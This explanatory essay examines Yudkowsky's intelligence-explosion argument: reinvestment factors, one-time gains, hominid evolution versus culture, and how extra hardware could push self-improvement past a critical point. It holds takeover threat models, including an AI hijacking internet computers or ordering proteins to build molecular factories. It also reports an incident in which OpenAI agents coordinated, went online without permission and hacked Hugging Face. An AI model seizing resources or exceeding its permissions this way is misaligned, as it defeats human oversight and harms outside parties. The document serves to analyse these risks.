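# One-time gains in Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics"

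## What the 2013 report asks, and two meanings of "one-time gain"

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine designs a more capable machine, which designs a better one still, and so on until the latest machine far exceeds any human mind. The statistician I. J. Good put the idea forward in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," a condition that *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* quotes in full.

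Many people have since disputed the word "unquestionably". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. He left aside the arguments that intelligent machines are impossible in principle and asked how much further a mind improves when it uses its present ability to improve itself. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The reinvestment can go into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The process levels off if the returns are poor and keeps growing, perhaps explosively, if they are rich.

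Yudkowsky asks how quickly an AI that can invent smarter minds could become more intelligent if it tried to improve as fast as possible and met no obstacles beyond those that exist today. This question is narrower than whether AI will speed up the economy. The economist Robin Hanson had already modeled an economy that runs software copies of human brains as workers, and concluded that it would double in size every few months. But nobody in that model is smarter than a human or invents a smarter mind. Yudkowsky set aside regulation and the AI's own preferences for later. If even the fastest possible improvement is slow, there is little point in designing an AI that holds back.

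Growth has followed different curves in different domains. A fixed chess program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power increases exponentially. World economic output has grown roughly exponentially, and evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky thinks these facts describe returns on different kinds of investment, and that it is a mistake to choose one as the precedent for AI. He proposed that each side write down explicit curves relating investment to output and say which ones past observations rule out. He left that work as an open problem, and his own argument in the report is informal.

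### The nuclear pile and three values of k

To illustrate reinvestment, Yudkowsky described the first critical fission reaction that people ever produced, in December 1942, on a University of Chicago rackets court. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had stacked bricks of uranium and graphite into a pile. A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons that can split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. The chain reaction dies away if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

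Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held k down. Each time the team drew one rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep rising. Although k was only 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. Those fourteen doublings raised it about sixteen-thousandfold.

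The reaction could easily have grown faster. About 0.6% of the neutrons from a split uranium atom are delayed, arriving when short-lived fission products break down, and the rest are "prompt". For prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If the prompt k had been 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a nuclear explosion, k may be around 2.3. The pace therefore depends on how many further events each event leads to and how long those take to arrive.

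For minds, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to, and waiting for a new chip factory has the same effect as the late neutrons. Yudkowsky added that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. Fermi also understood his pile well enough to calculate in advance that it would go critical between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers of uranium bricks, an advantage that AI researchers lack.

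Three ranges of k lead to three scenarios. If k is below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky called the "intelligence fizzle". The argument for it is that most problems involve searching exponentially large spaces, where researchers soon use up the easy finds. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log(w), and if it adds that to its effort, it gets log(w + log(w)). For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, these are 6.908 and 6.915, and further rounds don't change the third decimal. In this scenario, engineers could build a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it was not worth the money.

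A k slightly above 1 gives the "intelligence combustion" scenario. Billions of clever people already reinvest their discoveries, which produces steady exponential growth. On this view, moving from carbon brains to silicon ones changes little. AIs join the economy gradually, no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the progress in computer science, and growth accelerates smoothly. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, who had predicted economic doubling times between a month and a year.

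The "intelligence explosion" proper needs a prompt k well above 1. Humans compounded their gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's low-level algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, and could do much of it quickly by rewriting its own code or by buying or stealing time on existing servers. Yudkowsky expects such an explosion, which people in the debate call a hard takeoff, or FOOM, in which an AI improves itself very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability. Much of his confidence comes from the hominid record, where he sees no sign that each further improvement was harder to evolve than the last.

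### Bonds, compilers and Hanson's objection

Not every gain that an agent puts back into itself counts as reinvestment in this sense. During a late 2008 blog debate with Hanson about self-improving AI, Yudkowsky (2008) explained the difference in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a story about money. A friend earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He then buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year, planning to spend the $500 and roll the bond over indefinitely. He believes he has discovered compound interest because some of his earnings have raised his rate of earning, but the rate has risen only once. His cumulative earnings after t years used to be 100,000t dollars and are now 100,500t, which is still a straight line, but half a percent steeper.

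Now suppose he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and puts 80% of the interest into more bonds. The holding y grows in proportion to its own size:

dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y, so y = 100,000e^(0.04t).

It doubles about every seventeen years and reaches some $739,000 after fifty. Had he spent all the interest, it would still stand at $100,000.

Yudkowsky proposed distinguishing a loop from a single gain by testing whether a $10,000 windfall would change later growth. A man who buys one $100 bond every year fails the test because, although his income keeps rising, the windfall doesn't change how much he invests. A man who invests half of any money he finds passes. Strictly, so does a man who invests 0.1% of everything he earns, though his loop is extremely weak. At 5% interest, a holding that grew only by reinvesting 0.1% of its interest would take about 14,000 years to double. Yudkowsky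 reserved the term "sustained recursion" for a loop in which gains repeatedly raise the rate of later gains.

He tried the test on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Intel's engineers use computers to design computers, which looks like a feedback loop. Yudkowsky, who said he had no inside knowledge of Intel, guessed that the doubling time would rise from eighteen months to nineteen if the engineers had to use machines from ten years earlier, and fall to seventeen if they received sealed machines from ten years ahead. He thought the change would be small because computing power was not what held the engineers back. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would cluster the old machines and spend a little more.

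He contrasts this with an imaginary case in which the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they make. If they had chips six doublings ahead, all their work would go 64 times as fast, including their work on the next chip.

A program can improve itself and still gain almost nothing from repeating the process. In *… Recursion, Magic*, a post from ten days earlier, Yudkowsky considered an optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code and makes the result run faster without changing what it computes. A programmer can run the compiler on its own source code and get a faster compiler. But the new compiler applies the same optimizations as the old one, so running it on that source code again produces an identical program.

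There is an exception, which he worked through. Some compilers search for optimizations and run out of time before they finish, and then speed does help, because a faster compiler covers more of the search. Say the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the speedup it finds is proportional to the work it does. On the second pass it does 1.2 times the work and finds a speedup of 1.2 × 20%, or 24%. On the third it does 1.24 times the work and finds 24.8%. Later passes give 24.96% and 24.992%, ever closer to 25%. As a multiple of the original speed, the limit is

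1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

Each speedup leads to another one a fifth of its size, so k = 0.2. For any k between 0 and 1, the sum is 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5 the compiler would end up twice as fast, and with k = 0.9 ten times as fast. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. Fermi's plateaus had the same form, since while k stayed below 1 the neutron level climbed to a ceiling that rose as k approached 1.

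The bond pays every year, so even a tiny rate of reinvestment eventually compounds, whereas the compiler benefits from each speedup only once. Whether a self-improving AI would resemble the bond or the compiler depends on where its next gains come from, not just on whether it has a loop. Yudkowsky's example of a rich loop that stalled is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb to find new rules of thumb, and it could revise the rules for revising rules. Eurisko became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having played a human before. But its changes to itself led to too few further changes, even with Lenat pruning its rules by hand.

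Hanson thought the word "recursion" covered two different things. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, which MIRI reprinted in its ebook of the debate, he wrote that if recursion means accelerating growth, it is an open question whether any particular AI would have it. Recursion could also mean a loop of factors that each encourage the next, but growth does not accelerate in some such loops. He also complained that the model in the post left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include.

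Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither. Adding a recursion means taking a process whose output depends on elapsed time, y = F(t), and making its growth rate depend on that output instead, dy/dt = F(y). The recursive process need not take off. If its current output is flat or bounded, it can sit at a bottleneck "for a billion years", which he said is why self-optimizing compilers do not go FOOM. He also claimed that with sublinear returns the recursive process would be slower than the original, but his own example, a logarithm, does not support this. From any starting point above 1, dy/dt = log y eventually outgrows y = log t, although it stays far short of exponential growth, so the compiler is a better example of how little a recursion can add.

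The printed exchange ends with Hanson asking what separates a "tremendous" influence of one factor on another from a "fractional" one. The 2013 report gives a dividing line at k = 1. But Yudkowsky had no measurement of k for any mind, so he had to argue from history.

### The gains a skeptic would subtract

Section 3.2 of the 2013 report, "One-Time Gains", is about thresholds in the human past rather than the single jumps and loops of the bond story. At each threshold, our ancestors acquired a new kind of ability, such as passing on knowledge through language. Yudkowsky introduced these thresholds as "one-time gains that should allegedly be factored out of predicted future growth". He wrote "allegedly" because this is the view of a skeptic, who would subtract them from the human record before using the rest to predict the gains of smarter machines.

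In 2008 Yudkowsky used the one-time gain to describe a mechanism that falls short of an explosion, whereas in 2013 his critics use it to discount evidence for his view. An event can be a one-time gain in one sense but not the other. Humans acquired language once, so a skeptic will want to subtract it. But language also raised the rate at which people made later discoveries, which makes it much more than a single $500 coupon in the bond story.

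Faster hardware and unused computing power also fit the everyday sense of a one-time gain, but Yudkowsky discusses them elsewhere in the report, in his explosion scenario and in the section on brain size, where he considers whether added hardware alone could raise an existing AI design's k from below 1 to above 1. In the section on speed, he calls a possible jump in how fast an AI thinks a "one-time huge gain". In 2008, he used the term "resource bonanza" for a sudden large increase in the computing power an AI can use, with its algorithms unchanged.

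## Case one: the human lead over chimpanzees

### The argument from hominid evolution

Natural selection is a crude way to improve a brain. It reshuffles genes, adds random mutations and keeps whatever helps at the moment. Yet over millions of years it kept producing smarter hominids, and Yudkowsky judges that their intelligence grew at least in proportion to the amount of selection. If improving intelligence stays equally difficult, he argues, a mind that improves itself will get stuck when its own improvements are tiny compared with what evolution accumulated, and will improve faster and faster when they are large enough. He expects few minds to stay between those outcomes for long.

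An obvious objection is that the fossil markers are arbitrary. If 3.2 million years separate fossil A from fossil B, and 1.8 million separate B from C, those intervals mean little unless we also know how much smarter each species was than the last. Yudkowsky admits to some hand-waving when he points to throats suited to speech, preserved tools and campfires, and a graph of brain sizes that looks straight or curves slightly upward, but he has two better arguments.

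One argument concerns the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the species should evolve a smaller brain and use less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Better brain algorithms must therefore have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, though we can't tell from this by how much.

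The other argument comes from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, where N is the population size. With N at 100,000 and s at 3%, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 770 generations. With s at 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If each improvement to the brain had helped much less than the one before, the evolution of intelligence would have slowed almost to a halt. More intense selection on brains doesn't remove this problem, because a mutation still needs a decent advantage to spread.

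Both arguments measure fitness, which is only loosely related to problem-solving. Yudkowsky mentions sexual selection: if everyone wants the cleverest mate, being slightly cleverer brings a large reward that an engineer would not get for being slightly better at engineering. With that reservation, the evidence suggests that better brains kept bringing benefits up to the human level. How much of human achievement is due to better brains is a separate question, on which the skeptic has a stronger case.

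### Who gets the credit for the Moon landing

Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but they are also far more numerous and communicate far better. Section 3.2 of the 2013 report begins with the problem of dividing the human lead among numbers, writing and better brains without counting any part of it twice. Yudkowsky compares this to an investment portfolio that returned 20% last year, where the better the stocks did, the worse the bonds must have done. As an invented example, if humans outperform chimpanzees by a factor of a million and pooled knowledge accounts for a factor of 100,000, individual brains account for a factor of ten.

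Yudkowsky presents the issue as an exchange between two sides. One side answers the question of how to divide the credit by saying that intelligence and communication depend on each other. If chimpanzees had brain implants that passed skills directly from one to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. This is a fair objection to any neat division, since there is no natural way to split credit between two causes that are both necessary. But it doesn't settle the forecast, because one can still ask what happens when brains improve and communication stays the same.

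The skeptic answers that speech and writing changed how knowledge accumulates. Discoveries now outlast the people who make them, and people centuries apart can work on the same problem. If no further invention of this kind remains, the great gains of human intelligence came mostly from a one-time change, and a larger brain will not produce them again.

But perhaps language has brought humans only 1% of the way over the communication threshold. Humans can describe a skill to each other but can't transfer it whole, while AIs could copy themselves and transfer their thoughts, like thousands of telepathic Einsteins.

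The skeptic can accept this and still doubt that the remaining 99% is worth as much as the first 1%. Yudkowsky illustrates the doubt with a fixed population of 100 million, in which a civilization's returns depend on the largest amount of thinking that anyone can accumulate. He gives no formula, but a simple one, which is an illustration and not his, makes the point concrete:

usable labor = 1 + c(N − 1)

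N is the number of people, c is the share of everyone else's work that one person can build on, and the 1 is that person's own work.

| Population | Share of others' work one can use | Usable labor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1,000,000 |
| 100 million | 99% | about 99,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

In a population of 100 million, going from no sharing to 1% multiplies the labor each person can use by about a million, and going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by about 99. In a group of a thousand that shares 1%, each person has about eleven times as much usable labor as someone in a population of 100 million that shares nothing. But if the larger population shares 1%, each of its members has about a thousand times as much as someone in a group of a thousand that shares everything. A small group of perfectly telepathic minds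 would therefore not overtake a large civilization through telepathy alone.

A 99-fold gain is still large, though smaller than a million-fold gain. Which step yields the larger gain also depends on the population. Among a thousand people, raising sharing from zero to 1% multiplies usable labor by 11, and raising it from 1% to 99% multiplies it by another 90. In this formula, the first step is larger only in groups of more than about 9,700. Yudkowsky says that the result depends on the details of one's assumptions.

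He also notes that such a model would not suit a uranium pile with neutron-absorbing impurities in its bricks, because any noise or inefficiency would make the conclusion less clear. Slightly reducing the impurities could also take such a pile past k = 1, so a modest late improvement can matter more than all the earlier ones.

His other objection is that the printing press, and the industrial revolution after it, apparently brought even larger returns, which would be surprising if humans had crossed the one threshold that mattered when they began to speak or write. The skeptic can again reply that other causes may explain some of the gains, since population and scientific knowledge also grew between the first printed books and the steam engine. Still, the example is evidence that improvements in communication continue to matter after people can talk.

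### The threshold of generality

A similar argument concerns what a mind can think about at all. Humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees apparently cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. Under a "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, so the novel has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences.

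Yudkowsky traces the idea to the Church-Turing thesis in computer science. A universal Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Any system that can simulate one can therefore simulate everything in a very large class, which seems to include the laws of physics. By analogy, a mind that has become general in this sense could not become more general.

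Yudkowsky uses linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, as a counterexample. Many people have tried to learn it and failed, and some probably never could. Suppose such a person were immortal, never got bored and had an endless paper tape. This person could follow rules on the tape to simulate John von Neumann's brain step by step. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person would not, because nothing in the person's own brain would represent the subject in a usable way. An immortal mouse would also be over the Church-Turing threshold, but nobody expects it to do much mathematics.

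Being able to simulate any thought given unlimited time is thus different from being able to think it. Yudkowsky prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, rather than call human intelligence general without qualification. An obvious further threshold would be the ability to rewrite one's own code and build a new way of representing each problem. He also finds it harder here than with communication to argue that the first 1% brings most of the benefit.

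The linear algebra example does not rule out one version of the skeptic's argument. The physical universe may offer only a limited number of useful possibilities, and human-level abstraction may be enough to understand nearly all of them, which would leave a more general mind little to find. This "end of science" scenario has some support, because every future technology that people can now imagine seems to be within human understanding, including molecular machinery that nobody has built. Yudkowsky calls this weak evidence. The sample is also biased, since people would not have imagined a technology that they could not understand.

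### The combined argument and Yudkowsky's reply

The usual comparison sets a whole civilization against one chimpanzee that cannot talk to other chimpanzees or grasp algebra. Most of the human lead comes from large numbers of people pooling their knowledge, above a level of abstraction that chimpanzees never reached. One human with a somewhat larger brain would not get that lead. Humans are qualitatively smarter than chimpanzees only because they crossed a threshold that lets some of them learn linear algebra, and no such thresholds remain. Taken together, these points leave little of the lead to attribute to bigger brains or better algorithms, so the human record gives no reason to think that an AI with those advantages would outdo humans as humans outdid chimpanzees.

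Yudkowsky replies that in a sense every gain is a one-time gain. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and a species cannot acquire the same mutation twice, yet inventions and mutations keep coming. He sees no justification for expecting them to stop at any particular point. He readily believes that hominids crossed real thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is 99% of the way over one of them rather than 10% or 0.03%. He doubts even more that all the big thresholds are in the past. He thinks several further ones are already visible, because humans cannot expand indefinitely onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. He adds that claims about one-time gains are hard to confirm or refute from raw growth records.

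This is a good answer to anyone who predicts that progress will stop near the human level. They need to explain why the last important threshold happens to be at the level of the first species able to discuss the question.

The combined argument, however, is the more modest one that human history is poor evidence for large gains above the human level. To rebut it, Yudkowsky would need to show that a good part of the human lead came from better brains as such, and he doesn't try to measure that in section 3.2. His list of abilities that humans lack does give a reason to expect large gains, but that reason comes from thinking about computers and would be just as strong if hominids had never evolved. And if growth records can't show that the thresholds have run out, as he remarks, they can't show that more are coming either. His reply to this skeptic therefore mostly shifts the burden of proof.

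Some of the evolutionary argument still holds after the one-time gains are subtracted. Hominid brains grew for millions of years before anyone could write, and each increase had to justify the extra energy it used. A skeptic could answer that learning from others made the larger brains worth having. In that case, the growth partly reflects culture too, and one cannot assume that the same returns would have appeared without it.

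### Later disputes over culture and evolution

The timing of the human leap supports the skeptic's view. Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the leap has unfolded gradually since the first humans appeared, long after the human and chimpanzee lines parted, and has accelerated in recent centuries. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science and mathematics as people today, but no culture that could teach them. Culture therefore accounts for much of the difference between early and modern humans. This explanation does not readily extend to the difference between early humans and chimpanzees, because no one has found a way to give chimpanzees a human culture they can use.

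Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained the leap differently in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that the traits evolution selects for change smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in the way that a technology is useful, so in his account their usefulness could jump. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as they can, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

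In an online discussion that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later published, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage. He argued that a brain selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans was general enough to build a nuclear plant, even though our ancestors were never selected for metallurgy or nuclear physics. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar one.

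Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that AIs would become general earlier in their development than primates did, and so be weaker at that point. But he denied that years of moderate economic impact must follow, because developers could then put a hundred times as much computing power into the project. He also rejected the assumption that small design changes have small effects, giving the example of a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than with one of 1.001.

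Human evolution shows that a small change in design can lead to very wide abilities, but not that AI developers will make such a change suddenly or that nothing of great economic value will come first. Yudkowsky also granted that the path from hand axes to nuclear plants needed "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". The skeptic in section 3.2 wants to subtract additions of this sort, such as language and science.

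*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the case for culture in more detail. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods that kept its behavior acceptable stop working. People who expect one often cite the human leap as a precedent. Pope thinks a single bottleneck explains that leap. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only genetic changes pass to their offspring.

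He puts rough numbers on the waste. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step evolution takes. Once humans could pass on knowledge, some of that learning began to accumulate. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Individual brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the sudden change was the removal of the bottleneck on passing on knowledge.

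Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than spreading it over millions of small ones that they then delete. They do train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the multiple were ten, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so recovering all of their training would add little. He concludes that if people understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, they should stop citing evolution as evidence about AI.

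He does not rule out a fast takeoff, since AIs might speed up AI research or gather new data for their own training much faster than human scientists can. He expects either feedback loop to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture. His argument also allows for Yudkowsky's telepathic Einsteins, because copies of an AI that pass whole skills to one another as they work would gain something that efficient training alone does not provide.

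The weak point is Pope's first condition, that people understand what caused the leap. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a post from late 2025, cites Jan Kulveit's objection that researchers don't agree on which innovation mattered. It could have been symbolic language, more accurate imitation or new social structures. The post recasts the dispute in terms of "slack", the room a learning process has before an outside process corrects it. A commenter replied that this would not settle the dispute, because Pope's side would concede if AI training had a lot of slack, but Yudkowsky's side would not be reassured if it had only a little.

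Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), accepts that the transmission of ideas matters but thinks Pope has left out two other requirements for progress. People must also select the ideas that make sense and keep building on them. Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense and get better at judging as they work. For the same reason, he doubts that the supply of new data would limit an AI as much as Pope suggests. He points out that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

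If Byrnes is right, the ability to select and accumulate ideas without outside help may be a threshold that humans have crossed and AIs have not. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models did not have this ability to any significant degree, because they did not permanently retain what they worked out in a session. He expected that assessment to become outdated quickly. Mathematics would be a weak test of whether later models have crossed the threshold because, as he pointed out, proof-checking software can judge their ideas for them. Progress in moral philosophy or military strategy would be a better test, because those fields have no such checker.

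## Case two: an AI that gets more of the hardware that already exists

Brains, culture and population all grew during human history, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In a 2008 thought experiment, Yudkowsky changed only the hardware. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that is still improving itself, but so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned, and it appears to have stalled. The AI then gets far more computing power in a resource bonanza.

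The AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky thought this would require only fairly simple reasoning about a great deal of machine code. The AI might also rent computers legally, by selling a service in such demand that half the machines could earn enough to pay for all of them. The illegal route has become easier to imagine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents coordinated with one another, though each was meant to work alone on a cybersecurity test. They got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but they were after private information rather than computing power.

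How much the extra power helps depends on the algorithms. The chess computer Deep Blue searched huge numbers of moves and, like other chess programs, gained little from each addition of computing power. Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, relied on recognizing patterns, and human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they study. Yudkowsky placed his AI between the two and supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve itself 10 times as fast. The fifty years of work would then take five. He gave no general rule, but his figures would fit one in which speed grows with the fourth root of computing power, since 10⁴ is 10,000.

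Yudkowsky said this step is not itself recursive. So far the AI is like the man with the ten-year bond, whose rate of earning rose once. But every later improvement to its code will run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so each is worth more and more likely to lead to others.

### How extra hardware could push k past 1

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky uses a business example to explain why size raises the value of an improvement. Suppose an innovation costs $1 million and makes everything a company does 1% better. A $10 million company would gain about $100,000 and should turn it down, while a $1 billion company would gain about $10 million and should buy it. A better algorithm is likewise worth more to an AI with more hardware, so a jump in hardware could raise k.

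The effect of a higher k depends on where k started. For example, if the jump doubles k from 0.2 to 0.4, the total gain from an initial improvement, 1/(1 − k), rises from 1.25 to 1.67, and then growth stops. If it doubles k from 0.8 to 1.6, a process that would have leveled off at a total gain of 5 no longer levels off. Successive rounds bring gains of 1, 1.6, 2.56 and 4.1, and the tenth round after the first brings about 110.

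Yudkowsky compares an AI that gets more existing hardware to a nuclear pile that goes critical because someone adds more of the same uranium bricks. His scenario starts with an AI already capable of significant self-improvement, not a large supercomputer that wakes up by itself. Some incautious group, excited by the early results, then runs the AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky admits that he sees "very little way to get any sort of quantitative grasp on this probability".

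A single jump can matter this much if, as Yudkowsky expects, self-improving minds either get stuck or take off. He calls this a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy. Even the few in between move toward takeoff as they slowly improve. On this view, once one jump has moved the AI from stuck to taking off, its own improvements sustain the takeoff, and nobody has to keep supplying new hardware.

A commenter on the 2008 post found a gap in this argument. If a mind improves in proportion to its ability, so that dy/dt = my, it grows exponentially for any positive m, and nothing in the equation makes slow growth rare. An AI that improved by 2% a year would never level off, but its growth would not be an explosion. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds humans would experience as gradual are a small part of all possible speeds, just as most of the universe is too hot or too cold to live in. Another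 commenter replied that an AI starts out tied to human timescales, because humans do the early work on it and build its parts. That is a good reason to expect some time in the middle range, though we can't infer from it how long.

### Fast gains first

The pace also depends on how soon each gain can go back into the process, as it did in Fermi's pile. In footnote 40, Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded over the 8,760 hours in a year, the hourly investment grows about 6,300-fold, and it passes 100-fold after 192 days. An AI would therefore rewrite its code before it built a chip factory. Buying time on existing computers falls between the two in speed, and it makes further changes to the code more valuable.

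The comparison assumes that the hourly gains keep coming. If they ran out after 1,000 hours, the total would be only 2.7-fold and the slower investment would yield more. Yudkowsky accepts that changes to the code will eventually reach a ceiling, but each one-time gain has to last only until the AI can reach the next. In his opening scenario for the explosion, the quick improvements run out, but by then the AI is smart enough to do something new, such as working out the structure of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which then build faster processors.

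The example now looks wrong. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and no molecular factories followed. The general point about timing has held up better. Chan and colleagues also distinguish software advances, which a company can use in its research almost immediately, from hardware advances, which usually require years of manufacturing and construction first. But they add that training a leading model can take three months or more. With four rounds a year, each round would have to multiply the AI's ability about ninefold to match the 6,300-fold total. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, though nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

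### Are the returns to computing power logarithmic?

If returns are logarithmic, as in the fizzle scenario, a 10,000-fold increase in hardware brings four small gains, one for each tenfold increase. Yudkowsky replies that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Australopithecus* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, and that von Neumann did not need a brain even twice the average size.

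This is evidence against the claim that smarter minds always need exponentially more hardware. It is weak evidence about the bonanza, in which the hardware grows and the algorithms stay the same. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, and he notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Some living people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent.

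Recent AI models' test scores have grown roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them, but their effect on research productivity may grow faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an index that combines models' results on many tests. Over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in training computing power has added about the same number of points, roughly 15 by the figures the paper uses. The paper roughly estimates that each point has lately made AI research about 9% more productive. If that rate held, a tenfold increase in computing power would multiply productivity by about 3.6, which is a better return than Yudkowsky's fourth root gives.

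Even so, the loop would not sustain itself, because by the same estimate each point would have to add at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware or people. The authors stress how uncertain these numbers are, and they think the return has been rising. For now, their figures are consistent with an AI industry that gains a great deal from added hardware but has not yet passed the critical point.

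### How much hardware is left to take

In Section 3.3 of the 2013 report, Yudkowsky considered another objection, that the first advanced AI might already be running on a large fraction of all available computing power, leaving little more for it to take. He could not rule this out, although he expected algorithms to matter more than hardware. He replied that an AI that needs so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, and so has more to gain from improving them. Starting a slow AI on vast amounts of hardware, in the hope of having time to react, might therefore not slow its growth overall. He called himself "generally uncertain about this point". The reply is a somewhat persuasive defense of a fast takeoff, but it relies on better algorithms instead of a large gain in hardware.

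The largest AI companies are now much closer to the situation in this objection than to that of the AI on a thousand processors. The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip in the world, its computing power would have grown about ninefold. By the fourth-root rule, that would make self-improvement 1.7 times as fast and cut fifty years of work to about twenty-nine.

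OpenAI also roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, the ninefold gain from seizing all the world's AI chips would have put the company about nineteen months ahead of its usual schedule.

The remaining chips are not simply idle, either. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026, the price of renting computing power was up about 30% for the year. Large deals still happen. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center from xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, or a quarter of what Anthropic had been using a few months earlier. But such deals may not remain possible for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than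 the total hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new chips.

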